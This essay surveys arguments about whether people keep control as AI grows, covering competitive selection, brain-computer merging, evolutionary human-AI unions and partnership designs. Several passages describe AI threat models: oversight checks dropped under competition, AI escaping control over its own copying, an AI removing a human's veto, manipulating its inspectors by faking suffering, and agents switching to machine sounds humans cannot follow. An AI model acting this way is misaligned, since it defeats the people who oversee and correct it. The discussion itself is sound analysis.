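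Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the people who would resist. How people respond to AI depends on what they expect from it, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can start the run that ruins it. If people expect to lose their place, serious political conflict could break out long before machines could replace everyone. He also cites the historian Alex Roland's view that technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

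Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies that profit from automation to spend money opposing that resistance in politics and public opinion. They may be too confident of this. Still, Jedlička's objection makes the outcome harder to predict, not more favourable to people, since a failed revolt could leave them with less influence than before.

### Selection among AI systems

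Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, puts the argument in terms of natural selection. Selection can occur without genes. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, it requires that individuals differ, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems will probably meet all three conditions, because companies will adapt them to different purposes, build new versions from old ones, and copy those that do best.

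Hendrycks describes how oversight could disappear without anyone deciding to give up control. At first, people at a company check an AI system's work carefully. After months without a correction, the company drops the checks to save time. It then gives the system broader goals, perhaps with access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. A less scrupulous company replaces the instruction not to break the law with an instruction not to get caught. Because its system has more options, that company tends to do better, and other companies imitate it.

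One reply is that AI systems might keep people around for variety, since a mixed group often judges better than a single expert. Hendrycks answers that this works only while people have something to add. A jury may be more accurate than one expert, but not if it mixes adults with toddlers. Selection also need not favour minds that feel anything, a possibility Bostrom explored in 2004.

Selection favours whatever traits the environment rewards. People have bred dogs for thousands of years to be friendly and obedient, and dogs have spread much further than wolves. Obedience could also be an advantage for AI systems while people decide which ones to buy, copy and switch off. But Hendrycks expects the buyers to compete too, and to choose performance over safety when they can't have both. People would also lose their role in selecting traits if AI systems took over the design of their successors.

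Hendrycks's argument also requires several competitors. A company or government with no serious rival could keep a slow human part in its AI for as long as it wanted, because nobody could overtake it. Hendrycks imagines a hopeful scenario in which one company, OpenMind, dominates the market and its trustworthy researchers shape almost every advanced AI, but he considers this highly improbable.

### Ownership without work

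People might also keep their influence by owning the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that wages will end but points out that some people, though only a small fraction, will still earn a significant income from capital. Restrepo suggests spreading the gains more widely, either through a universal income or by treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns.

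*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* borrows an analogy from the writer Beren, who compares humanity in such a future to the aristocracies that dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned almost all the capital, controlled politics and lived on rents, and they shaped their societies without farming the land themselves.

But owners have influence only if they use their ownership. Someone who lets an AI system manage her investments and spends the income on holidays has hardly any say in what the economy does. Her property also depends on courts and police, which brings back the question of why a state that doesn't need her should protect it. Thompson and colleagues warn that if a few people own most of the AI, their political power could overwhelm everyone else's.

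*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a future in which people have no leverage but may still live well. Superintelligent AI would have no use for people, and so no reason to exploit them the way farmers exploit animals. If it cared even slightly about human welfare, it could provide for humanity with a tiny part of its resources. A commenter replies that this outcome is very fragile, because slightly less concern would lead to extinction and slightly more would give human opinions some weight again. Even if it held, people would live well but have almost no influence on the long-run future.

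### Roles reserved for people

All these arguments assume that rivals are free to drop their human parts. Hendrycks agrees with Hanson that coordination could change this, though he says it would have to be unprecedented and global. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* proposes a more drastic measure, a pause that might delay superintelligence by a thousand years.

The more often the machines must wait for a person, the stricter an agreement would have to be. If the law required a human check in every ten-hour job of the earlier example, a country that obeyed would take 65 minutes over work that a cheating country could finish in six, so countries would be strongly tempted to cheat. If the law instead reserved one broad decision a year for people, and all the machines stopped for a day while people made it, the delay would be less than 0.3 per cent of the year. Countries could probably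 keep human judges, legislators and referendums on this basis, because a rival would gain very little speed by abolishing them.

Requiring a human signature is easier than requiring human judgement, though. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what existing laws mean. A legislator who did this could sign everything while deciding almost nothing. To decide for herself, she would need advice she had good reason to trust and time to understand the choice. If that left the machines idle for six months, the temptation to do without her would return.

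## The view that merging keeps humans in control

Supporters of merging would rather speed people up than pass laws that make machines wait for them. They propose linking human brains to computers so closely that the machine's abilities become the person's own. If this worked, rivals would gain little by dropping the human part, because it would no longer slow the system down.

### The case for merging

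Kurzweil expects people to add computing power to their brains until most of their thinking is nonbiological. De Garis described much the same outcome, but Kurzweil still calls the result human in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He thinks people are distinctive because they keep extending themselves beyond their limits, and that biology is only where they started. On this view, the machines would be part of us, so their share of the thinking would be ours too. This answers de Garis by changing what counts as human, but leaves open whether someone who began as a biological brain would still decide anything.

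Musk's argument is about speed. According to Teslarati, he compared a person, who types at about 10 bits a second, with a computer that communicates at a trillion. He said a high-bandwidth link to the brain could help bring about a symbiosis of human and machine intelligence and "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem". The first is how people can keep power over machines smarter than they are, and the second is how people can still contribute to the economy. Without such a link, Musk thinks AI would get bored waiting for people to communicate, which he said is "like talking to a tree" (Fortune, 2024).

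In Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk compares one possible future for humanity to how gorillas and chimpanzees live now, in zoos and small patches of jungle. He also has a political reason for merging, as he hopes that Neuralink, his brain-implant company, will help stop governments and large corporations from monopolising digital intelligence.

Musk expects the AI to feel like part of its owner. The blogger Tim Urban explained this idea in a 2017 essay, quoted by niplav in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, a review of the arguments for and against such devices. People say "I'm hungry" rather than "my limbic system is hungry", although that older part of the brain helps to produce the feeling. In the same way, someone whose AI layer solved a problem would think "Aha! I got it", and a disagreement with it would feel like being undecided.

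In *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, Sam Altman worries more about conflict. He argues that two species that both want to dominate the planet will fight over it, so everyone should want a single team. Otherwise, people may turn out to be a "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. Musk has used nearly the same phrase, according to the quotations collected at organism.earth, and he also calls merging the best case. Altman defines merging loosely. It could mean electrodes in the brain or everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot.

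Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay from early 2024, describes a scenario in which everyone heads a company with a thousand AI employees, and argues that some kind of augmentation is probably the only way to keep up with what they produce. It suggests headsets or earphones might be enough. Strad, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, hopes that an AI built as part of people would carry their values further into the future than a separate one with values programmed into it. This version of the argument bears most directly on the long run, though Strad grants that the difference between merging and replacement "could seem trivial given a long enough time frame".

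Musk's forecasts have become hard to reconcile with his hope that merging will keep humans in control. He told a Milken Institute conference that biological intelligence would eventually be less than 1 per cent of the total, Euronews reported. In 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk Says AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence* (2026), he expects AI to surpass people by so much that they become a tiny minority of all intelligence. In The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), an interview from July, he expects AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and thinks humans will no longer be in control in ten. A small share of intelligence is compatible with control, as the example of the company owner showed, but merging was supposed to prevent the loss of control that he now expects. If he is right about the date, implants would have to spread from a few patients to the people who run governments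 and laboratories in less than a decade to change the outcome.

### What implants do now

Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes that pick up signals from neurons, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Brain-computer interface* (2023). Basenor's *Neuralink in 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that 12 people with severe paralysis had received Neuralink implants by September 2025. The number may well have grown since, but these recipients are patients who need treatment, not healthy people trying to keep up with AI.

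Altman has his own company in the field, Merge Labs. It was valued at $850 million before it fully launched, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Debrief's *Altman's Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds*. The blogger dataojitori (2026) writes in *The Merge is a Business Plan* that OpenAI led an investment in the company on 15 January 2026. Investors' enthusiasm isn't evidence of how fast anyone can communicate through a device.

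In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister describe two brain implants tested by university researchers. One turned a paralysed person's intended handwriting into text at 90 characters a minute (published in 2021), and the other decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute (published in 2023). The table compares these rates with those of ordinary ways of communicating and of Brainfingers, a brain-computer interface that users tested against a mouse in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*.

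| Channel | Bits a second |
|---|---|
| Brainfingers, pointing at targets | 0.32 to 0.47 |
| Implant, intended handwriting | 1.5 |
| Implant, attempted speech at 62 words a minute | about 5 |
| Mouse, same pointing tasks as Brainfingers | 4.78 to 6.37 |
| Expert typing | 10 |
| Listening to a talk in English | about 13 |

The pointing and language rates come from different kinds of tests, so small differences between them mean little. The rate for attempted speech is based on the assumption of five characters per word and one bit per character, which Zheng and Meister also use for typing.

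Five bits a second can let someone who can't speak or move talk to her family again, but it would be slower than typing for someone who can type. Musk accepts that treatment comes first. According to Fortune, he said Neuralink could perhaps consider augmenting healthy people after thousands of patients had used the implants safely for years, though it already plans to give patients a faster data rate than people normally have. None of the devices in the table comes close to that rate.

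Devices that write to the brain do simpler things. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, cites an experiment in which electrical stimulation gave the user of a robotic arm a sense of touch and better control of the arm. Other implants stimulate the brain to treat epilepsy or Parkinson's disease. These can change a person's life, but they don't convey facts or arguments. Jiang adds that present devices cover little of the brain, pick up weak signals, lose stability over time and respond too slowly.

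### Seventy-two kilobytes a day

Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information a second. They count only differences that matter to the task. A typist conveys something by pressing one key and not another, but nothing by pressing the same key harder. An expert types 120 words a minute, or two a second, with about five characters in a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is

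2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits a second.

At that rate, a person who never paused in 16 waking hours would convey 576,000 bits, or 72 kilobytes. That is about 115,000 typed words, roughly the length of a long novel. A computer sending a trillion bits a second could send that much in less than a millionth of a second. Real people convey much less. According to MuskWiki's *Human–AI symbiosis*, Musk reckons that a person averages under one bit a second over a whole day, or less than 11 kilobytes in total.

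Musk and his critics agree that people communicate slowly but disagree about why. Musk blames the fingers. If he is right, an implant that bypassed them would let people communicate their thoughts much faster.

Zheng and Meister test this with the sport of blindfolded Rubik's cube solving. The competitor studies the cube, then covers her eyes and solves it from memory, so her perception and most of her movement happen at separate times. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One world-record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, which is about 12 bits a second. Competitors spend about as long studying the cube as turning it, whereas studying should be far quicker if fingers were the bottleneck. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second even through an implant, and say that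 he could use a telephone instead.

In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei calls the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", but thinks that unconscious processes such as walking could show much higher rates. Zheng and Meister's table includes some higher values, such as 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 39 for speech in 17 languages. The implant maker Matt Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, accepts that behaviour stays below about 50 bits a second across a wide range of tasks. Even at 50 bits a second, a day's total would be only 360 kilobytes. The tiny muscular corrections that keep a person upright, however many bits they contain, are not instructions she would want to give an AI.

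A better objection is that all these experiments measure what people do with their bodies. Jiang says they can't rule out a faster internal stream of plans or meanings, and he treats its speed as an open question. He doubts that it is orders of magnitude faster, because brains evolved to control bodies and match their pace. He calls the contrary assumption, that human expression will speed up as the hardware does, the "BCI I/O myth".

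High-bandwidth implants may still be useful. The brain's activity is noisy and spread over many regions, so a device may have to record a huge amount of it to recover a few intended words reliably. Paradromics' *The Case for High-Data-Rate BCIs* argues against inferring from the 10-bit estimate that simple interfaces will do. The company could be right about patients even if Musk is wrong about healthy people, because faster recording helps a device voice a paralysed man's words more accurately without increasing the amount he has to say a thousandfold.

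### Steering with a few bits

A slow channel can still be enough for control. A ruler can choose peace over war with one yes-or-no answer. Twenty such answers can pick out one of about a million possibilities, and at 10 bits a second a person can give them in two seconds. Seventy-two kilobytes is enough for 576,000 answers.

People already control complicated things this way. Jiang points out that a skilled cube solver may make only a few decisions a second, such as which face to turn. Her muscles, her sense of touch and the cube's mechanism handle the rest. Language works similarly. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes a word as an index into a codebook that speaker and listener share. "Car" is a few bytes long, but the listener already knows about wheels, roads and doors. "Build a hospital" can set thousands of people to work because they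 already know what hospitals are for.

So a person could steer a vast AI by telephone if it shared her codebook and aimed to do what she meant. A faster link would help her correct misunderstandings sooner, but would not ensure that the AI acted on her corrections. AIs might also stop using her codebook among themselves. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents established that both were AI, then switched from English to modem-like sounds that no human listener could follow.

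The bigger difficulty is knowing which bits to send. A choice between two designs for a country's power grid takes one bit to express, but the person making it might need to read for a month before she knew which she wanted. Even at 45 bits a second, she could take in only about 324 kilobytes in a 16-hour day. Her AI could write her a summary, but her choice would then depend a lot on what the summary left out.

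### Bostrom's and Milford's objections

Bostrom raised this problem for sending data into the brain in chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014). The human retina already transmits nearly 10 million bits a second, and a large part of the brain is devoted to interpreting this data. Sending in more would hardly help anyone think or learn faster unless engineers also upgraded the parts of the brain that interpret it, which make up almost the whole brain. That would require a "whole brain prosthesis", which Bostrom says is just another name for artificial general intelligence. Since a computer "might as well have a metal casing as one of bone", anyone who had such a prosthesis could skip the surgery.

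He also listed more immediate problems. Implanting electrodes can cause infection, bleeding and cognitive decline. In one study, Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, attention and verbal memory. Patients may accept such risks for relief from a severe disability, but a healthy person would want a very large benefit, and she can get most of the benefits of a computer from a screen.

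Better electrodes could reduce the medical risks. The argument about the prosthesis is harder to answer, though, like Hanson's, it leaves room for interfaces to help while machines lack some human ability. AI has advanced enormously without implants since Bostrom wrote, which makes it less likely that interfaces will lead to superintelligence before AI does.

Some people hope that implants will instead load knowledge or skills into the brain. Jiang argues that this can't work for skills such as playing the piano, because a pianist's brain activity is shaped by her own hands, muscles and years of correcting mistakes. Another person's hands would need different signals. He leaves open whether a device could ever write facts or abstract ideas into the brain, which would matter more than piano skills for keeping up with AI.

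Replying to Musk in The Conversation, the roboticist Michael Milford asks what the brain would contribute to the partnership. He imagines an airport guard whose implant scans thousands of faces and alerts her to security risks. The machine can scan more faces than she can, but changing a picture by less than 1 per cent may make it mistake a person for a bicycle. She might not be fooled, so for now there is a reason to include her.

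Milford expects there to be less reason to keep humans involved as machines improve, with technology outpacing the brain "by a million to one". The obvious job for a person is to check whether the machine's decisions are ethical, but she may be unable to check a decision based on more data than any brain can comprehend. The guard's advantage depends on a particular weakness in the machine, which engineers can work on. An ethical check is different, because people may care that a human made it even if a machine could predict her answer.

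### Would merging make AI safer?

Bostrom's chapter is about whether brain-computer interfaces could produce superintelligence. niplav asks whether they could make someone else's superintelligence safe, and complains that nobody has clearly explained how merging would do that.

The review considers several possible meanings. An AI could show a person possible outcomes, read from her brain how much she liked each one, and aim for those she liked most. Engineers could replace the part of an AI that makes long-term plans with an augmented human, leaving the machine to handle the short term. Or they could let the person overrule the machine's decisions directly. niplav sees some promise in the first two, but doubts that a brain stores its owner's ultimate goals separately from her habits and plans, in a form an AI could use. An AI with different goals from hers would also have a strong reason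 to remove her ability to overrule it.

If the machine's goals differ from its human partner's, she is an obstacle inside its own control system, which gives it a reason to remove her even without competition between firms. Merging then helps only if the machine already shares her goals or doesn't pursue its own single-mindedly. According to niplav, Urban's comparison with the limbic system hides this difficulty, because no part of a healthy brain is a much cleverer agent with different goals from the rest.

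niplav's main argument is that most proposals for merging just make interaction faster. Someone with a keyboard can already inspect an AI's workings, rate its answers and correct it. If an implant let her do this twice as fast, the benefit would disappear as soon as the AI became twice as capable. By the same reasoning, a tenfold improvement would last a little over three doublings and a thousandfold improvement about ten. At one doubling every year or two, even the thousandfold improvement would be gone within 20 years. Zheng and Meister expect people to redesign roads once all the drivers are machines that think at thousands of bits a second. Humans would then be wise to keep off them, as snails should.

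Ten or twenty years could still matter a great deal if people used the time to settle how AI should behave. niplav adds that interfaces could improve memory, help scientists understand the brain and perhaps bring uploads closer. But they would also help the people trying to make AI more powerful, so safety research would gain ground on that work only if safety researchers had better access to the devices. After collecting the arguments, niplav considered work on interfaces about one and a half times as valuable for AI safety as before, but still expected more from other approaches, such as studying what happens inside AI systems.

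### Which way control runs

A link that lets a person direct a machine may also give the machine influence over that person. Altman, who wants the merge, says this influence has already begun. "Our phones control us and tell us what to do when," he writes, adding that social media feeds determine how people feel. He was getting addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to resist, even though he could have put the screen away.

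If an AI could write to the brain, niplav warns, it might take over its user and have her copy it onto other computers. People have had a lot of practice at resisting lies, because their ancestors lived among others who tried to manipulate them, but none at resisting interference with their neurons. A device that only reads the brain would avoid this danger, but the AI could still manipulate the person who studied it. If it understood the tools she used to inspect its workings, it might make them show signs of suffering so that she would pity it and give it more freedom.

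Reading alone also wouldn't give Musk what he wants, because something has to put the AI's answers into the owner's mind for them to arrive as her own thoughts. The better this works, the harder it is for her to be suspicious. She can doubt an adviser because she knows the advice came from someone else, but she has no such reason to doubt an idea that arrives with the feeling "I got it." An AI that had also shaped her wishes could pass the earlier test of influence by carrying them out.

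The problem also arises, in a milder form, when the machine is honest. *Humanity's Next Leap* describes a hypothetical AI that could state its user's desires better than she can, and write the essay she has in mind within seconds. But many of the intentions in a brain are half-formed. Jiang notes that a word may become active in the brain's language system while it is only one of several candidates, and that people prepare actions they then cancel. He argues that a decoded signal counts as someone's own expression only when she has selected, recognised and authorised it. She does this at human speed, and a system that skips her confirmation to go faster has to decide which of her passing thoughts she meant. Milford raises a similar question about prejudice, since a machine that filtered out its user's unconscious biases would first have to decide which of her reactions were biases.

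Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, turns this limit into a simple model. Let Φ be the brain's processing capacity and F the flow of information between brain and machine that the person has to handle. The amount of processing she can do in order to give real consent is g(Φ, F), where g increases with both. Since her brain has to manage the flow, F can't exceed Φ. Therefore

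g(Φ, F) ≤ g(Φ, Φ).

The machine's capacity doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so no increase in it can raise the limit on what she can genuinely agree to.

The result depends on Kitamura's assumption that any processing that directly determines whether consent is valid must happen in the person's brain. Kurzweil could reply that the machine is part of the person, so its agreement is her agreement and the limit disappears. But then nobody could tell whether she controls the machine or it approves its own plans on her behalf. Kitamura's solution is to add living brain tissue grown in a laboratory, which raises the limit in the model but also increases the risk that the person becomes someone else.

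A company would probably make the implant and update its software, so a third party would have access to the link. This is a problem for Musk's hope of keeping intelligence out of the hands of large corporations. Companies can already influence what people buy by changing what their phones recommend. A company that could change what an implant makes attractive might influence what its user wants in the first place, including whether she wants to keep the implant. She could partly protect herself by choosing a device that can't write to her brain, or one that she can switch off for a week while she thinks a decision over. But during that week she would think at her old speed and be behind anyone who left theirs on.

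## The view that humans and machines could become one lasting unit

Someone who can switch off her implant for a week is still separate from it. But people and AI might come to depend on each other so completely that neither could function without the other, as happened long ago to two microbes whose descendants became the human cell. Nobody could then gain by dropping the human part, because the rest wouldn't work.

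In a 2025 opinion piece, the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested that humans and AI could become "an integrated evolutionary individual" (opening reproduced by the blogger Bownds, 2025, in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*). They admit the idea is speculative, but see early signs of it. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), these include AI's influence on people's careers and choice of partner, and people's growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions.

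In the future that Rainey and Hochberg describe, people supply reproduction and energy while AI handles information. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) summarises this as humans becoming "subcomponents of an AI-coordinated entity". Musk, by contrast, wanted AI to be a new layer of the person.

### How separate lineages become one

An evolutionary individual is something that reproduces and that natural selection can act on as a whole, under Lewontin's conditions of variation, inheritance and unequal success. A bee is an evolutionary individual, and so is a honeybee colony, as Rainey (2023) explains in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, because colonies produce new colonies that resemble them. A human society isn't one because, although it may expand and replace its neighbours, it doesn't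 produce offspring societies as a honeybee colony produces new colonies.

Several times in the history of life, individuals have joined to form a larger individual. Genes joined into chromosomes, and single cells into many-celled bodies. Biologists call such a transition "fraternal" if the partners are relatives, like the cells of a body, and "egalitarian" if they are unrelated. A union of humans and AI would be egalitarian, though the partners would not necessarily be equals.

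It is hard to see how such a union could begin, since the partners have to reproduce together before selection can improve how they do it. Rainey proposes that their surroundings can impose joint reproduction, which he calls ecological scaffolding.

Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell demonstrated this with two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. They started 60 mixed communities in separate wells, with equal numbers of each strain. Every 48 hours they discarded 30 communities and used small samples from each of the other 30 to start two new ones. When they discarded communities at random, the green strain, which grew faster, had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an equal mixture, both strains survived.

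The experiment shows that an outside rule can keep a slower partner in a union that would otherwise lose it, but not that the union would last once the rule ended. Rainey expects continued selection to favour bacteria that keep the mixture balanced by themselves, and he cites mathematical models in which they still do so after the rule ends.

Rainey thinks a similar rule could bind people to AI. Suppose a law required everyone to carry an AI device and parents to copy its contents onto their children's devices. Each child would then inherit both genes and an AI shaped by the parents' use of it. Families whose people and devices worked well together might leave more descendants, and over many generations people might become unable to live without their devices. Rainey points out that parents already hand down phones with their apps and data. He also worries that a state or religious group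 could tamper with what the devices passed on.

### What the mitochondrion shows

Rainey and Hochberg's main precedent is the complex cell, the kind that makes up animals and plants. *The Roles of Mitochondria in Human Being's Life and Aging* estimates that a bacterium began living inside another microbe, an archaeon, about 1.4 billion years ago. The bacterium's descendants became mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy, and lost all but a few of their genes. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that the parts of a new individual repeatedly become simpler in this way.

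A tiny part of a system can be important and lasting. The mitochondrion has a very small share of the cell's genes, yet nearly every complex cell still depends on it after more than a billion years. The human part of a hybrid could likewise shrink to a quadrillionth of the thinking and remain essential to the rest.

A cell depends on its mitochondria for energy, but they don't control it. Free-living bacteria divide whenever conditions allow, while the cell largely controls when mitochondria multiply. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey argues that the lineage that starts a union needn't end up in charge of it. When an archaeon and a bacterium combined to form the complex cell, the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the bacterium came under its control. People could likewise end up in an "essential but subordinate role", even though they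 had created the AI.

Hochberg is less worried about this. According to the Max Planck Institute, he says such a change would be neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening, because many of life's great transitions took autonomy from the parts but produced more complex and stable forms. That is true of the wholes, but it offers little comfort to someone who wants to know how the parts fared. People also care about their autonomy in a way that bacteria don't.

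Being indispensable gives a part power only if it can withhold what it supplies, as workers do when they strike. Mitochondria can't do this, and selection would tend to remove the ability from people too. Rainey expects companies built around AI to select, train and keep the people who comply with its routines. If the combined unit lasted because of this selection, people would remain part of it but lose their bargaining power.

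Merging into one unit might not produce a single mind either. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that an evolutionary individual needs further organisation to be a cognitive individual too. A honeybee colony reproduces as a unit, but that alone doesn't give it one stream of thought. A human-AI lineage could last a million years without anyone in it feeling that the machine's ideas are their own, which is the experience Musk hopes for.

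### What held the cell together

Four conditions help explain why the mitochondrion's union with its host has lasted.

- The partners reproduce together. When a cell divides, each new cell gets some of the mitochondria, which have no other normal way of leaving descendants.
- New cells resemble their parents, so selection can favour cells whose partners work well together.
- Conflict between the partners stays limited. Human children get mitochondria almost entirely from their mothers, and Rainey thinks inheritance from both parents would lead to harmful conflicts.
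- Mitochondria do something that the host couldn't do for itself.

Humans and AI could easily meet the condition that offspring resemble their parents. Software copies itself almost perfectly, and a copy of an AI keeps what the original learned, whereas a child isn't born knowing what her parents know.

Shared reproduction is much harder. A company can copy an AI onto a thousand servers without anyone having a child, and a child whose parents both have implants is born without one. *Evolutionary Perspectives on Human-Artificial Intelligence Convergence* compares brain-computer interfaces with the union that produced the complex cell, but a person and a device that are physically joined still reproduce separately. Even Rainey's law wouldn't be enough if the AI on a mother's device could also spread through a data centre. The law would have to prevent every other kind of copying to tie the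 AI's future to her children's.

Rainey and Hochberg described a future centred on a worldwide AI that persists and coordinates people but doesn't replicate. By the standard of Rainey's later paper, from 2026, such an AI could change how humans evolve, but the combination of humans and AI would not be a full evolutionary individual because it would not itself reproduce. Rainey considers AI inherited from parents the clearest candidate for such an individual.

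Inheritance from parents is also very slow. The 35 rounds of the bacterial experiment took 70 days, while 35 human generations take roughly a thousand years. Engineers would replace the AI many times before selection had much effect on the people.

Companies could form such a unit faster. Rainey imagines a firm storing its routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions in an AI, then copying the AI to a new site, where it would recruit staff. The new firm would resemble the old one, and competition would favour the kinds of firm that spread best. But this unit could reproduce without its workers having children. Its human part would be a set of jobs, which the firm could fill with anyone suitable or eventually with machines.

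### Who controls the copying

Parts of a body sometimes become independent of it. Tasmanian devils suffer from a facial cancer whose cells pass from one animal to another, and a similar cancer spreads among dogs. These cells began as part of an animal's body but now form their own lineages. They still need animals to live in, but their survival no longer depends on the health of any particular one. An AI that people had made part of their lives could become independent in the same way if it could arrange its own copying.

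Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry consider this a serious danger. Their 2026 paper, summarised in the Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which people decide which AIs reproduce, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from the environment. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they distrust even the breeder scenario because imperfect control over copying will favour whichever AIs are best at escaping it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Farmers mostly bred animals for traits that didn't help them escape, but AI developers select for intelligence, which might help AIs do so.

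In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry defends a more optimistic view that he developed with Simon Friederich. It rests on a biological distinction set out in an article from Human Progress. A species is domesticated if humans control its reproduction and feral if it has regained that control. By this standard, AI is domesticated as long as people decide which systems to copy. But *The Selfish Machine* accepts that superintelligent AIs that went feral could gravely endanger human societies.

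Both sides therefore attach great importance to who controls reproduction. In the cell, that control lies largely with the nucleus rather than the mitochondrion. People still decide which AIs to build and copy, so their role is closer to that of the nucleus. If they hand those decisions to AI, they may remain part of the union, but their role will move towards that of the mitochondrion.

### A function that machines can't take over

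AI now depends on people far more than people depend on it. If everyone stopped working tomorrow, power stations would fail and nobody would replace broken chips, whereas humans lived without AI for hundreds of thousands of years. Rainey recognises this imbalance and expects selection to make people dependent too. But AI could become less dependent on people over the same period, as robots learn to build factories and run power stations. The mutual dependence would then be temporary.

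Mitochondria lasted because their hosts had no substitute for them, but one lineage lost them after perhaps a billion years of partnership, once it had other ways of doing what they did. In 2016 biologists reported that *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla, had no mitochondria. It lives where there is little oxygen and gets its energy in other ways. Its ancestors had also acquired bacterial genes that took over another essential job, assembling the clusters of iron and sulphur that many proteins need.

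If people's role were to supply energy or labour, they would be easier to replace than mitochondria, because engineers can deliberately look for substitutes. Humans are most likely to keep a permanent role in things that count only because a human does them, such as giving consent. A machine can't give human consent, but a civilisation could stop requiring it and still have the energy it needs.

### Is partnership the only stable future?

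If the right conditions don't arise on their own, people might create them. Some supporters of partnership go further. They compare it with four other arrangements and argue that it is the only stable one in which humans remain meaningful agents.

- In the "Adversary" arrangement, humans and AI fight until one side gains control.
- In the "Slave" arrangement, AI is obedient property, but organisations that let their systems plan and set goals outcompete those that don't.
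- An "Isolated Mind" can only give advice. It is of little use if people ignore the advice, and effectively in charge if they always follow it.
- A "God" runs everything, with people as its dependents.

In the "Partner" arrangement, AI becomes part of human institutions but needs human agreement to act, and people need AI for what it can do.

This conclusion depends on wanting to preserve human agency. Its supporters concede that the God arrangement might be stable for the machine. They reject it because people would lose their leverage, and over a long enough period nothing would stop the machine from discarding them. That is a good reason to oppose the arrangement, but it could still happen. Even if the argument succeeds, it only shows what people who want to keep their agency should aim for, not how likely civilisation is to achieve it.

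Its supporters propose several ways to enforce the partnership. No AI could move money, launch weapons or control infrastructure without coded approval from several systems under human supervision. Developers would train AI systems so that they couldn't succeed without human feedback, and people could veto what the systems did. Future systems might also work much better with decades of private data from particular people, so they would perform worse if they left those people. Competition among many developers would keep any one AI from dominating.

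Someone could reverse all of these design choices. An organisation that skipped human approval would gain the same advantage that is supposed to break up the Slave arrangement, and with more competing developers, more organisations would be tempted to try. Private data is also a weak bond, because an AI can leave with a copy.

The supporters reply that a central controller lasts only if it serves the needs of its parts, as a brain must keep its cells alive. But a brain would die without its cells, so this reply works only while the AI still needs people. Without that dependence, somebody has to enforce the partnership, for instance by catching an organisation that has stopped asking for human approval. Nobody has to do this for a cell and its mitochondria, because a cell that loses them will almost always die.

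## The view that the route matters mainly for the people involved

If nobody can enforce a partnership between humans and AI forever, people may eventually drop out of the combined system. People will still live through the years before that, on either the partnership or the autonomous route. On one view, the choice of route matters mainly for how it affects them during those years. The argument for this view has three premises.

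1. On either route, machine intelligence ends up doing nearly all the thinking.
2. Once it does, the long-run trajectory depends very little on which route led there.
3. What happens to people on the way depends a great deal on the route.

If all three are true, the choice between the routes is chiefly a choice about people.

De Garis's doublings and Hanson's data centre support the first premise, and few people would dispute the third. The argument depends mostly on the second, which doesn't follow from the first because someone who does a tiny share of the thinking can still direct the rest. The argument from competition supports the second premise best, since rivals under the same pressures may end up alike however they began. But the premise is false if people on the collaborative route can make a lasting decision early on, and the conclusion is also doubtful if only one of the routes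 ends in machines that have experiences.

Consequences that fall only on humans need not be minor. Suppose the automated civilisation's machines killed everyone in its thirtieth year, then carried on as the hybrid civilisation's machines would have. By the second premise, the long-run trajectory would hardly differ, so the deaths of eight billion people would count purely as a human consequence.

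### Growth or replacement

People who survive the change may also care how it feels. Goertzel cites Kurzweil's frequent point that a "machine takeover" looks quite different if humans are the ones becoming machines. If this happened slowly enough, people would feel they were turning into a new kind of humanity, whereas on the autonomous route they might feel that something alien was replacing them.

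Over the same twenty years, one translator might get a better implant every year or two, until she reads forty languages and can't remember what it was like to look up a word. Another might watch a program take over her work and retire on a pension. The machines may be equally good and produce the same translations, but the first translator would say she had grown, while the second would say she had lost her role.

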